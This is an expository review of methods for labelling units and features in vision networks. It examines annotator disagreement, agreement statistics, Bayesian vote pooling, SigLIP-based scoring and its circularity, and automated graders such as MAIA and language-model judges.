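The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.018. In each network, Linear Explanations leads the runner-up by just over one standard error of the difference, if we treat the scores as independent. Its lead is more believable because it came first in both networks, but these scores alone don't establish a large advantage. Describe-and-Dissect, whose labels people had strongly preferred when they saw only top images, came last in the vision transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues think that methods based on the highest activations often produce labels too specific to describe weaker activations, and that methods using language models are less consistent from unit to unit.

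### How to read a correlation of 0.18

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that the label accounts for. For the two best average correlations, 0.18 and 0.15, that is about 3% and 2%. We can therefore predict very little about a typical unit's activation from whether an image shows the concept in its label. This is good evidence that the labels are poor summaries of the units' behaviour over ordinary images.

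A low correlation between a concept and a unit's activation is weak evidence that the unit is unselective, because the correlation also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept appears in one image in a thousand and raises a unit's average activation by five standard deviations. Suppose also that activations are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, both among images that show the concept and among images that don't. A threshold halfway between the two averages would then catch 99.4% of the images that show the concept and wrongly flag 0.6% of the others. Most people would call this unit a detector for the concept. Yet the correlation would be only 0.16, because nearly all of the variation in activation occurs among images that don't show the concept. If the concept appeared in one image in ten, the correlation for the same unit would be 0.83.

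A low correlation can also come from a weak association with a common concept. If the concept appears in one image in ten and raises the unit's activation by only 0.6 standard deviations, the correlation is 0.18. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how common each concept was and compare the unit's activations on images with and without it.

Correlation is more useful for comparing labels than for grading a unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested how reliably different measures scored correct labels above wrong ones, using units whose correct label was already known, such as those in the output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation came first with 0.88, while precision on strongly activating images got 0.67.

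The scores are also low because a single label can't predict the activation of a polysemantic unit well. Annotators' mistakes lower the scores too, especially for rare concepts, where even a small error rate can produce more false positives than there are real examples. There may also be better labels that none of the five methods found.

Both sets of units come from the end of a network, so the study doesn't show whether labels describe units better in higher layers. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection might have done better on lower layers or on networks trained on scenes, because Broden's concepts suit those cases better. AlexNet's conv1 to conv5, the layers in the 2017 vote, would be a natural place to try the same test.

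## What does it mean when annotators disagree with each other?

In MILAN's training data, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, three people described one unit in the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The descriptions share few words, but the three people may have noticed the same pattern, since whiskers are thin lines that radiate from a nose. Or the unit may respond to several patterns and each person picked one, in which case no single label would fit the unit.

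### Five sources of disagreement

Careless errors are the simplest source of disagreement. An annotator misreads the instructions, skips half the pictures or clicks the wrong button. These errors seldom repeat, so they show up when the same person labels the same unit again weeks later and rejects the earlier answer.

People may also choose different words for the same idea. For a unit in a ResNet-152, one person wrote "objects that are in pairs" and another wrote "two of the same object next to each other". If wording is the only difference, each writer should accept the other's phrase, and both phrases should fit the same pictures in a new set.

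Descriptions at different levels of detail give a different result in that test. One person described an AlexNet unit as "legs of birds and animals", and another described it as "upper portion of animal legs". Every picture that fits the second phrase also fits the first, but a picture of a horse's hoof fits only the first.

Annotators may disagree because some patterns have names that only specialists know. Laypeople looking at mammograms might write "white blob", "cloud" or "star" where radiologists would all write "mass with a spiculated edge". If lack of expertise is the cause, experts will agree with each other about a unit more than laypeople do, and laypeople will agree more once they learn the term.

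Finally, the unit may have no single meaning, like the polysemantic unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. One annotator may write "dogs" and another "cupcakes". Neither has made a mistake, and training would not make their labels agree. Researchers can detect this by asking each annotator to mark the pictures that their phrase fits. The two sets would hardly overlap, even though both annotators would agree about which pictures show dogs.

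Task instructions can add to the variety in labels. MILAN told workers that the highlighted regions might all show the same thing or several different things, so a worker who listed separate things and one who looked for a common theme were both following the instructions.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that separates some causes of disagreement when several people label the same items more than once. If everyone struggles with the same items, the items are difficult. If one person differs from the rest in the same way on many items, that person has a stable tendency or a different interpretation. If people contradict their own earlier answers, they probably made careless mistakes.

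The researchers fitted the model to four people's judgements of whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A judgement counted as an error if it differed from the consensus. On the model's log-odds scale, the tendency to err varied most between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between people (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). A similar result for units would mean that some units are hard for everyone to label. Carelessness would then be an unlikely main cause of disagreement, but the result would not show whether a unit is hard to label because it is polysemantic or because it responds to a clear pattern with no common name.

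An annotator's stable habits are hard to see in a single answer. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied the same sentence pairs, for which the four annotators had also explained their labels in writing. The researchers reduced the influence of the sentences and trained a classifier to recognise who had written each answer. It was right 57% of the time from one answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from an average of 50 answers. If each person labels only a few units, researchers will therefore struggle to distinguish habits from occasional mistakes.

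### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions on which two annotators give the same answer, but it depends heavily on how often they say yes. Suppose two annotators each say yes 90% of the time without looking at the pictures. Both will say yes in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both will say no in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance.

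Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses two quantities that *Beyond kappa* defines: the observed agreement $p_o$ and the expected agreement $p_e$, which is how often the answers would match if they were unrelated. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative below that. If our two annotators agree on 85% of the labels and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each of them had said yes half the time, the expected agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

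This matters for yes/no tests of labels, because annotators may accept most of the labels they see. In the 2017 vote, they accepted 91% of the human labels at conv5 and 37% of the automatic labels at conv1. Two people accepting labels at random would agree 84% of the time at the first rate and 53% at the second. So percentage agreement should be higher wherever annotators accept nearly everything, even if they pay no attention. Calculating kappa for the vote itself would require knowing how individual annotators voted on the same labels.

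However, annotators can get a low kappa without guessing. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, when annotators say yes to most cases because most really are positive, kappa gives them no credit for it. For example, two annotators who each make random errors 13% of the time will agree on 77% of labels. Their kappa is 0.55 if half of the labels fit, but only 0.19 if 95% fit.

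In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, another index, AC1, instead stays very close to the percentage agreement when all the matching answers are of one kind. But no index can show whether annotators recognise bad labels if the test contains hardly any, so a test needs some deliberately wrong labels, like the random words in *CLIP-Dissect*.

### How many votes does a rare concept need?

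When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can make most yes votes wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% for Mechanical Turk workers. Suppose workers with that error rate judge 1,000 images, one worker per image, and 10 of the images show a lizard. The workers recognise about 9 of the lizards, but they also say yes to about 129 of the 990 images without one. Only about 6% of the images with a yes vote show a lizard.

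Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined votes using Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior, the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has voted. In one version the prior was 1% for every image, or odds of 1 to 99. A yes vote is about 6.7 times (0.87/0.13) as likely when the concept is present as when it is absent, so each yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and each no divides them by the same amount.

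| Votes | Probability that the image shows the concept |
|---|---|
| One yes | 6% |
| Two yes | 31% |
| Three yes | 75% |
| Four yes | 95% |
| Two yes, one no | 6% |

With three workers per image, a majority vote would accept an image with two yes votes and one no, although the odds are about 15 to 1 against it containing a lizard. It would accept about 46 of the 990 images without lizards, along with 9 or 10 images that do contain them.

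The 1% prior did only about as well as majority voting when the researchers used the combined votes to estimate correlations. This was probably because they had deliberately sampled images that seemed to show the concept, so 1% was too low for many of those images. When SigLIP supplied a separate prior for each image, they needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

The calculation assumes that every worker has the same error rate on every image and that workers' errors are independent. This is reasonable for slips but not for shared confusions. If one worker mistakes a salamander for a lizard, others probably will too. Suppose 5% of the images without lizards show salamanders, and workers wrongly say yes to 80% of these and 9.5% of the rest. Their overall false-alarm rate is still 13%, but after three yes votes the probability that the image shows a lizard is only 20%, compared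 with 75% if errors were independent.

Shared confusions of this kind are probably common. Chew and colleagues analysed sentence data in which ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. They identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which probably exaggerates the effect, but the variation between items supports the same conclusion. Units can cause shared confusions too, as when annotators in *CLIP-Dissect* accepted "underwater" as a label for a unit that probably detects blue.

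Researchers could check for this in the test that produced the 13% figure, because nine workers judged each image. If their errors were independent, a majority of the nine would be wrong on the same image only about once in 340 images. A much higher rate would show that workers were making the same mistakes.

The 13% error rate may not apply to other labels. The researchers chose clear concepts, so workers should make more errors on vaguer ones. But the researchers counted a worker as wrong whenever the answer differed from ImageNet's label, and some of those labels are wrong, so the 13% may include some correct answers.

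### Different names and different levels of detail

People often give different names to the same everyday object. In the ManyNames dataset, about 36 people named each of 25,000 objects in photographs. More than 90% of the objects got more than one name, and the average was 5.7, according to *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024). An object can have several names even when most people agree on one. If 31 people wrote "chair" and the other five each wrote a different name, the chair would have six names.

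In a second round, other workers helped remove naming errors. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) reports that most unsuitable names referred to the wrong thing in the picture, even though a red box marked the object. This mistake is probably easier to make with a unit, whose highlighted regions have blurry edges and often include several things. Asking annotators to point to what they named would catch the mistake.

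Experts can also disagree because they label at different levels of detail. *CheXthought* (2026) collected readings of chest X-rays and measured agreement on 22,712 images with at least two readings, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Kappa was only 0.23 for "Pleural Other", a category that covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lining around the lungs. Readers tended to name the specific problem instead of the broader category, so some may have disagreed on the category even though they saw the same thing.

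In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to identify tissue in images generated from a network's internal activations. The researchers grouped similar activations and generated an image to reproduce each group's average. For a set of eleven cancer types, kappa was 0.11. It rose to 0.37 when they counted all adenocarcinomas, which are cancers of glandular tissue, as one type. For a simpler set of five cancers, the same change raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.82. Broader categories increased agreement in both sets, but the gap between 0.11 and 0.82 also reflects the number of cancers in each set.

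Agreement also depended on the kind of picture. When the pathologists identified nine types of tissue in real scans, kappa was 0.75. It fell to 0.31 for artificial images that the researchers had generated to activate the network's output for each type as strongly as possible. The experts and categories were the same, so the extra disagreement came from the pictures. When people disagree about a unit, the cause may likewise be the way researchers have displayed it.

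Ordinary kappa treats "chair" and "furniture" as a complete mismatch, just like "chair" and "dog". *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss' kappa to cases where annotators can choose several categories or use a hierarchy of them. It recommends checking the result for each category, because an overall score can hide a problem in a single category.

### Units that need an expert

Some units are almost impossible for a layperson to label. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) trained four networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, to detect cancer in patches of mammograms. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist examined units from the networks' late convolutional layers. They saw the patches that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and could open the whole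 mammogram. They filled in a form on whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was and how it related to cancer.

The researchers compared the labels of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many units matched terms in it, such as spiculation (spikes around the edge of a mass), although the networks' training labels indicated only whether cancer was present. Other units had no clear connection with cancer, and some responded to both masses and calcifications. The experts had the vocabulary to describe what they saw, but they did not find a single meaning for every unit. On the form, the researchers asked them to describe each phenomenon they saw, so they could report a mixture instead of choosing one part of it.

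*DeepMiner*, a follow-up by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), selected the 60 units that most often influenced a ResNet-152's decisions about mammograms. A radiologist and a medical physicist labelled them, and at least one found a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 units (75%). This is a lenient count, because the two experts' average success rate could be anywhere from 37.5%, if they never named the same unit, to 75%, if they both named all 45. The figure also doesn't show how often they gave a unit the same name.

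Even among doctors, agreement seems to rise a little with training. In *CheXthought*, kappa was 0.750–0.771 for comparisons that included senior radiologists and 0.697–0.731 for comparisons between trainees. The gap between doctors and laypeople is probably larger. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may favour simple labels over complex ones that require specialist knowledge.

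### Free descriptions of features in six networks

Low agreement is easier to interpret alongside other measures. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured whether people described a feature in similar ways, whether their descriptions suited the pictures and how confident they felt. A separate task tested whether people could tell where a feature would be active.

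The study compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on large datasets for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features instead of units to reduce the problem of mixed meanings. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction.

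Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activated the feature, nine of its top images, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had no answers to choose from, so they could not succeed by elimination. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

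The researchers scored agreement by using a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then averaging the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. They scored plausibility by using CLIP to compare each description with close-up crops of the feature's top images. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, where chance is 0.19. For the clicks, 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible score.

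| Network | Agreement | Plausibility | Confidence | Click score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 0.493 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.519 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | 0.433 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | 0.458 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 79.6 |
| CLIP | 0.440 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | 0.443 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 71.4 |

The agreement scores are averages of text similarity, so 0.519 does not mean 52% of people agreed. Agreement was highest for ViT-B and ranged from 0.433 to 0.458 for the four foundation models. This may be because supervised training teaches a network to separate categories that already have names, which could make its features easier for people to describe in the same words.

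People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they agreed least on how to describe them. This casts doubt on the 2017 rule of using the most confident writer's phrase when the three writers disagreed. The evidence is indirect, because it compares averages for whole networks, and average confidence varied little between them. It does not show whether the most confident of three people is usually right about a particular unit.

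The click scores help to show whether annotators disagreed because they couldn't tell what a feature responded to or because they put it into words differently. People located features in DINOv3 and CLIP about as well as those in ViT-S, but their descriptions agreed less. They may have recognised many of these features without having an obvious name for them. For DINOv2 and SigLIP, click scores and agreement between descriptions were both low, so people probably had more trouble seeing what the features responded to.

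People did better on all three measures for networks with higher locality, meaning that each feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six networks, locality correlated at 0.82 with agreement, 0.91 with click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. Colin and colleagues suggest that people can name something specific when a feature is concentrated, but have to guess what several regions have in common when it is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored higher than DINOv2 on agreement and clicks.

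Six networks are too few to establish locality as the cause. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so locality's correlation with agreement between descriptions only just passes. A network's broad agreement with human judgements of similarity correlated slightly more strongly with agreement between descriptions, at 0.85, and the researchers acknowledge that properties like these may vary together. The correlation between locality and click scores could come partly from the method, because the researchers calculated both from heatmaps made in the same way.

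The small sample also weakens the null results. The correlation between agreement and segmentation performance was −0.69, which was not statistically significant but could still reflect a real relationship. Most of the networks were also similar in size. All the features came from the final part of each network, so the study does not show whether agreement changes from layer to layer.

### When disagreement is information

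Researchers who study human label variation argue that different answers can all be valid. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be right. On this account, annotators usually give their best judgement, and their answers vary because the item is ambiguous, they are uncertain or several answers are correct. Choosing one consensus label discards the information in that variation.

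Much of the evidence comes from language tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Annotation error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Preferences are more subjective than the contents of a picture, so this share may not hold for unit labels.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) developed a way to separate errors from valid variation. Four annotators labelled the 500 sentence pairs that Chew and colleagues later analysed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

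Annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the explanations that their writers still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept those that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of the rise to 0.69 is inevitable, because this filter removes labels that other people reject. Even after this filter, each pair had an average of 1.28 different labels. The researchers had chosen sentence pairs known to divide people, so valid variation may be less common elsewhere.

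The same procedure could work for units. Each annotator would write a phrase and mark the pictures that support it, then return a month later to judge everyone's phrases. If people rejected their own phrases, the disagreement was probably due to error. If they accepted one another's phrases for the same pictures, they had probably used different words for one idea. If each phrase fitted a separate group of pictures, the unit would probably be polysemantic.

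Some researchers already train on disagreement instead of removing it. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, named 69 of a sparse autoencoder's 2,048 features after tissue patterns in prostate cancer. Three pathologists had outlined the patterns in each tissue sample. For each small area, the features were trained to predict what fraction of the pathologists had marked a pattern, so an area they disagreed on counted as a partial example of that pattern.

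The features for cribriform glands, one of the patterns, could detect them in biopsies from another hospital without retraining. Given one image with the pattern and one without, the features would score the one with it higher about 85% of the time. So features trained on split votes can be useful, although this result alone doesn't show that they work better than features trained on majority labels. We also can't tell from a fraction why the pathologists disagreed. Two votes out of three could mean that the tissue was borderline or that one pathologist made a mistake.

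Keeping all three descriptions of the AlexNet unit with the whiskers would give researchers three hypotheses to test. They could show the network bicycle wheels, whose spokes radiate from a centre, and railings, whose bars stand in a row. If the wheels activated the unit and the railings did not, "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" would be the best of the three labels, even though only one person wrote it.

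## Can a model take the annotator's place?

In the 2025 study that measured labels against people's answers, SigLIP already did part of the annotators' work by helping to choose the images they saw and, in one set of scores, supplying the prior. Other researchers have used an image-similarity measure to predict whether people could make sense of a unit's top images, or have had language models write and grade labels. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

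### An image-text model as the judge

Oikarinen and colleagues scored each label without people by giving SigLIP the label and 10,000 test images. SigLIP produced a probability that the concept was present in each image. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these probabilities and the unit's activations, as they did with annotators' ticks in their human study. They used the resulting scores to choose the five methods that people would judge.

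In a later study by the same team, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 180 images per label, up from two people and 90 images. This table gives the average correlations for the vision transformer. "With prior" means the researchers combined people's answers with SigLIP's probabilities using Bayes' rule.

| Method | SigLIP alone | People alone, 2025 | With prior, 2025 | People alone, 2026 | With prior, 2026 |
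|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

In 2025, SigLIP and the annotators ranked the five methods in the same order on the vision transformer. Their orders on ResNet-50 differed only because SigLIP ranked Describe-and-Dissect fourth and the annotators ranked it second. With the 2026 answers, MAIA fell from third to last on the vision transformer, but the bottom three scores were too close for their order to mean much. SigLIP therefore seems able to identify the best methods, but not to distinguish between methods with similar scores.

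### How much the prior changes the scores

For Linear Explanations, the leading method, adding SigLIP's prior raised the score from 0.151 to 0.238 in 2025 and from 0.102 to 0.245 in 2026. Some of this rise may come from the prior correcting for annotators' random mistakes, which lower the correlation.

But the prior can also outweigh the annotators' answers. In the 2025 study, it could range from 0.1% to 99.9%. Suppose SigLIP gives an image a 99.9% chance of showing a snorkel, and both annotators say there isn't one. With the study's assumed error rate of 13%, their answers only cut the odds from 999:1 to about 22:1. The combined probability is still 96%, so the image counts almost fully as showing a snorkel.

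The 2026 study measured the annotators' error rate again, on ten units instead of five, and got about 23%. At that rate, each vote changes the odds by a factor of only 3.3, down from 6.7, so SigLIP's prior had even more influence relative to each vote. Between the two studies, the leading method's score from people's votes alone fell by a third, while its score with the prior barely changed. We would expect this if SigLIP were supplying much of the combined answer, whether or not SigLIP was right.

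### Is the leading method marking its own work?

The version of Linear Explanations in these studies also uses SigLIP to build its labels, looking for concepts whose SigLIP probabilities follow the unit's activation. Suppose a unit detects blue, and SigLIP wrongly gives "snorkel" a high probability for most blue pictures. The method may then choose "snorkel" as the label, and a SigLIP-based score would give that label a high score because of the same mistake. The fully automatic comparison used the same SigLIP model for both labeling and scoring, and the prior came from a smaller model in the same family.

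The human answers are the best check on this. When the researchers used them with a uniform prior, Linear Explanations still had the highest average in both networks and both studies. In the 2026 study, its lead was statistically significant over three of the other methods but not over CLIP-Dissect (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the vision transformer). With SigLIP's prior, those p-values fell to 0.002 and 0.004, so the significance of its lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on SigLIP.

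Circularity doesn't seem to explain most of the increase on the vision transformer in 2025, because methods that don't use SigLIP gained about as much from the prior as methods that do. The score rose by 57% for Linear Explanations, 57% for INVERT and 62% for MAIA. In 2026 the rises were 141%, 83% and 126%, which fits a circular advantage a little better, but MAIA's large gain must have another cause.

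Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a version of Linear Explanations that learns from ImageNet's class labels instead of SigLIP. Under SigLIP scoring, this version beat every other method on the vision transformer except the SigLIP-based version. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.179, behind CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. So the method does well on the vision transformer even when it doesn't use SigLIP to build labels, but its lead on ResNet-50 may depend on using SigLIP.

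Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, as the source of the prior barely changed the results. This is weak reassurance, since the two models are closely related and may make the same mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* also ran a more independent test, which scored the labels without annotators or SigLIP's probabilities. The test took classes from other image collections, found the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to each class name, and measured how well that unit picked out the class. Linear Explanations found the best units on average in all three collections, though in one it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726.

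### SigLIP compared with paid workers

SigLIP can be more accurate than a small group of paid workers. In the 2026 validation test, which used ten ResNet-50 units and took ImageNet's labels as the correct answers, SigLIP alone estimated a label's correlation about as well as 800 human ratings did. The main study collected 540 ratings per label, so by this benchmark its human-only scores were less accurate than SigLIP's, though free of SigLIP's biases. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone when fewer than 100 ratings per label can be collected, combining it with human ratings up to about 1,000, and using human ratings alone above that.

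This benchmark suits SigLIP, however, because the labels were ImageNet classes and broader categories, chosen to be fairly unambiguous, and SigLIP is good at recognising common objects. SigLIP was also compared with workers who were often wrong. Their Fleiss' kappa on the test units was 0.395, while three of the researchers rated a sample of the same material and reached 0.774. A smaller group of careful people might do better than both SigLIP and the crowd.

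Even the combined method had an expected error of about 20% in the correlation for a single label. Averaging over 100 units cancels much of that error, so the study's ranking of methods is more reliable than its score for any one unit's label.

### Predicting whether people can match a unit's pictures

An image-similarity measure can estimate, without any labels, whether a unit's top images have a visible theme. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated a task that Borowski and colleagues had designed for people. In that task, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. They then see two new images, one of each kind, and choose the one that they think activates the unit more.

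The machine version uses DreamSim, a model that researchers adjusted to match people's judgements of how alike two images are. For each new image, it calculates the average similarity to the nine strong examples and subtracts the average similarity to the nine weak ones. Call the result $\Delta_+$ for the image that really does activate the unit strongly and $\Delta_-$ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

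$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how quickly the probability changes. Suppose the strongly activating image has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other image has 0.35 and 0.40. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.30 and $\Delta_-$ is −0.05, so the measure favours the correct image. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

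Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with human results from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. They set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units. The correlation between machine and human scores was 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for individual units. The human scores are noisy because each unit received only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that this noise limits the unit-level correlation to about 0.82.

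They then used the score to make predictions about untested units. From GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the task with 236 people. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with a correlation of 0.85. This shows that the score can find units people will struggle with. However, selecting extreme units makes a high correlation easier to get, so the figure isn't evidence that the score works better on new units than on old ones.

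A similarity measure can rank networks almost perfectly and still misjudge many of their units, because errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged over many units. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlations stayed at 0.98 and 0.99 for networks but fell to 0.50 and 0.70 for units.

The human task also has a problem, because people can beat chance without useful strong examples. Colin and colleagues repeated the task after replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Guessing would be right half the time, but people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out an image that resembled the weak examples. In the original study, people had scored 83% on the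 ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer scores higher, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

The machine score also compares images with the weak examples, so it probably has the same flaw. Its close match with human accuracy shows that it predicts how well people do on the task, but people succeed partly by elimination. The score also doesn't involve words, so a unit can score 0.99 and still have the wrong label. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training networks to score highly may produce networks that do well on the measure but remain hard for people to understand.

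### An agent compared with human experts

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, a system that replaces the person who writes the label. In the paper's version, GPT-4V writes short programs that run experiments on a unit. For example, MAIA can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse and measure how the unit's activation changes. To reduce confirmation bias, it can have a separate instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

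MAIA labelled 100 units in each of three networks. Human experts labelled a random quarter of these units with the same tools, writing their own programs. MILAN, which describes top images without running experiments, provided a third set of labels.

To score the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 turn each one into prompts for seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven that should not, which gave 42 prompts for a unit's three labels. A second copy of GPT-4 matched each label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers then generated the pictures and measured the unit's activation. MAIA's labels predicted activation better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels.

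The final measurement is the unit's own activation, so a label can't score well just because it seems plausible to GPT-4. But the pictures depended on how GPT-4 interpreted each label, which may have favoured labels worded the way a related model writes. A label that is too narrow can also pass, which is the usual weakness of testing with generated images.

MAIA did much worse in the 2026 crowdsourced study. Using the newer GPT-4o, it had the lowest average of the five methods in both networks when the scores came from people alone. It sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as a label. The two results are compatible, because one test used generated pictures and the other used photographs from across the unit's range. The second study also had no expert labels, which might have scored just as low. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering, partly because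 it drew conclusions from too few examples. An agent built on one of the much stronger models released since then might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Language models as graders

More recent methods often use a language model both to write a label and to check it. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model is given up to five samples that strongly activate a feature and writes one sentence about them. It then decides whether the sentence fits other strongly activating samples and some random ones. These decisions give an F1 score, which is high only if the model accepts most of the activating samples and few of the random ones. A broad label can easily pass this test. If a feature responds to zebras and the label is "animals", every activating sample will fit, and most random samples may not show an animal.

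Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divide images into patches and have a captioning model describe each patch. A language model reads the captions for five top images, along with the feature's activation in each patch, and writes a label. Then a language model, possibly the same one, is given the label and the captions for five other top images and five random images, and predicts the activation in every patch. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

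The researchers checked this score in a user survey. They found that common measures of sparse autoencoder features did not correlate with the score or with one another, so a feature's apparent clarity depends on the measure a researcher picks. But their language models receive captions instead of images, so the label can't include a visual pattern that the captioning model leaves out.

The length of a label can also affect how reliably a model grades it. *LatentLens* (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether words fitted a marked region of an image, and compared its answers with people's. GPT-5 was more reliable with single words than with sentences, where it more often found connections that might not exist. This is a concern for MILAN and MAIA, whose labels are often long phrases.

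Studies of text features give clearer figures for how closely such graders match people. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used labels to predict when 30 features would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. Each person made 450 predictions, or about 15 per feature. If 14 or 15 predictions are correct for most features, one different prediction can change the features' order, so a grader can agree with people on nearly every prediction and still rank the features differently.

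In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system and two annotators decided whether the labels of 40 text features were good enough to pass. The system agreed with the two annotators on 95% and 92.5% of the features, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. But on a larger set of 250 features, replacing the system's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.6-Sol changed 13% of the pass decisions on one score and 20% on another.

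A bad label can also score well because of the test data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in public evaluation data can inflate the scores of automated methods. Comparing a method with human judgments on one dataset would not reveal such a shortcut unless some of the judged examples lacked it.

### Average answers and split votes

None of these comparisons shows that a model can predict when people will disagree. Suppose people choose correctly 75% of the time for a unit in the image-matching task. Half of them might understand the unit and always be right while the other half guess, or everyone might be right three times out of four. The machine interpretability score could predict the 75% exactly without distinguishing these cases. The human dataset records each choice with the participant's confidence and reaction time, so researchers could use it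 to test predictions of disagreement directly.

SigLIP's probabilities have the same limitation. A 50% probability that a stone is "veined" might mean that the picture is unclear, or that half of people would use the word. SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text, not from several people's votes on the same picture, so there is no reason to expect its 50% to match an evenly split vote.

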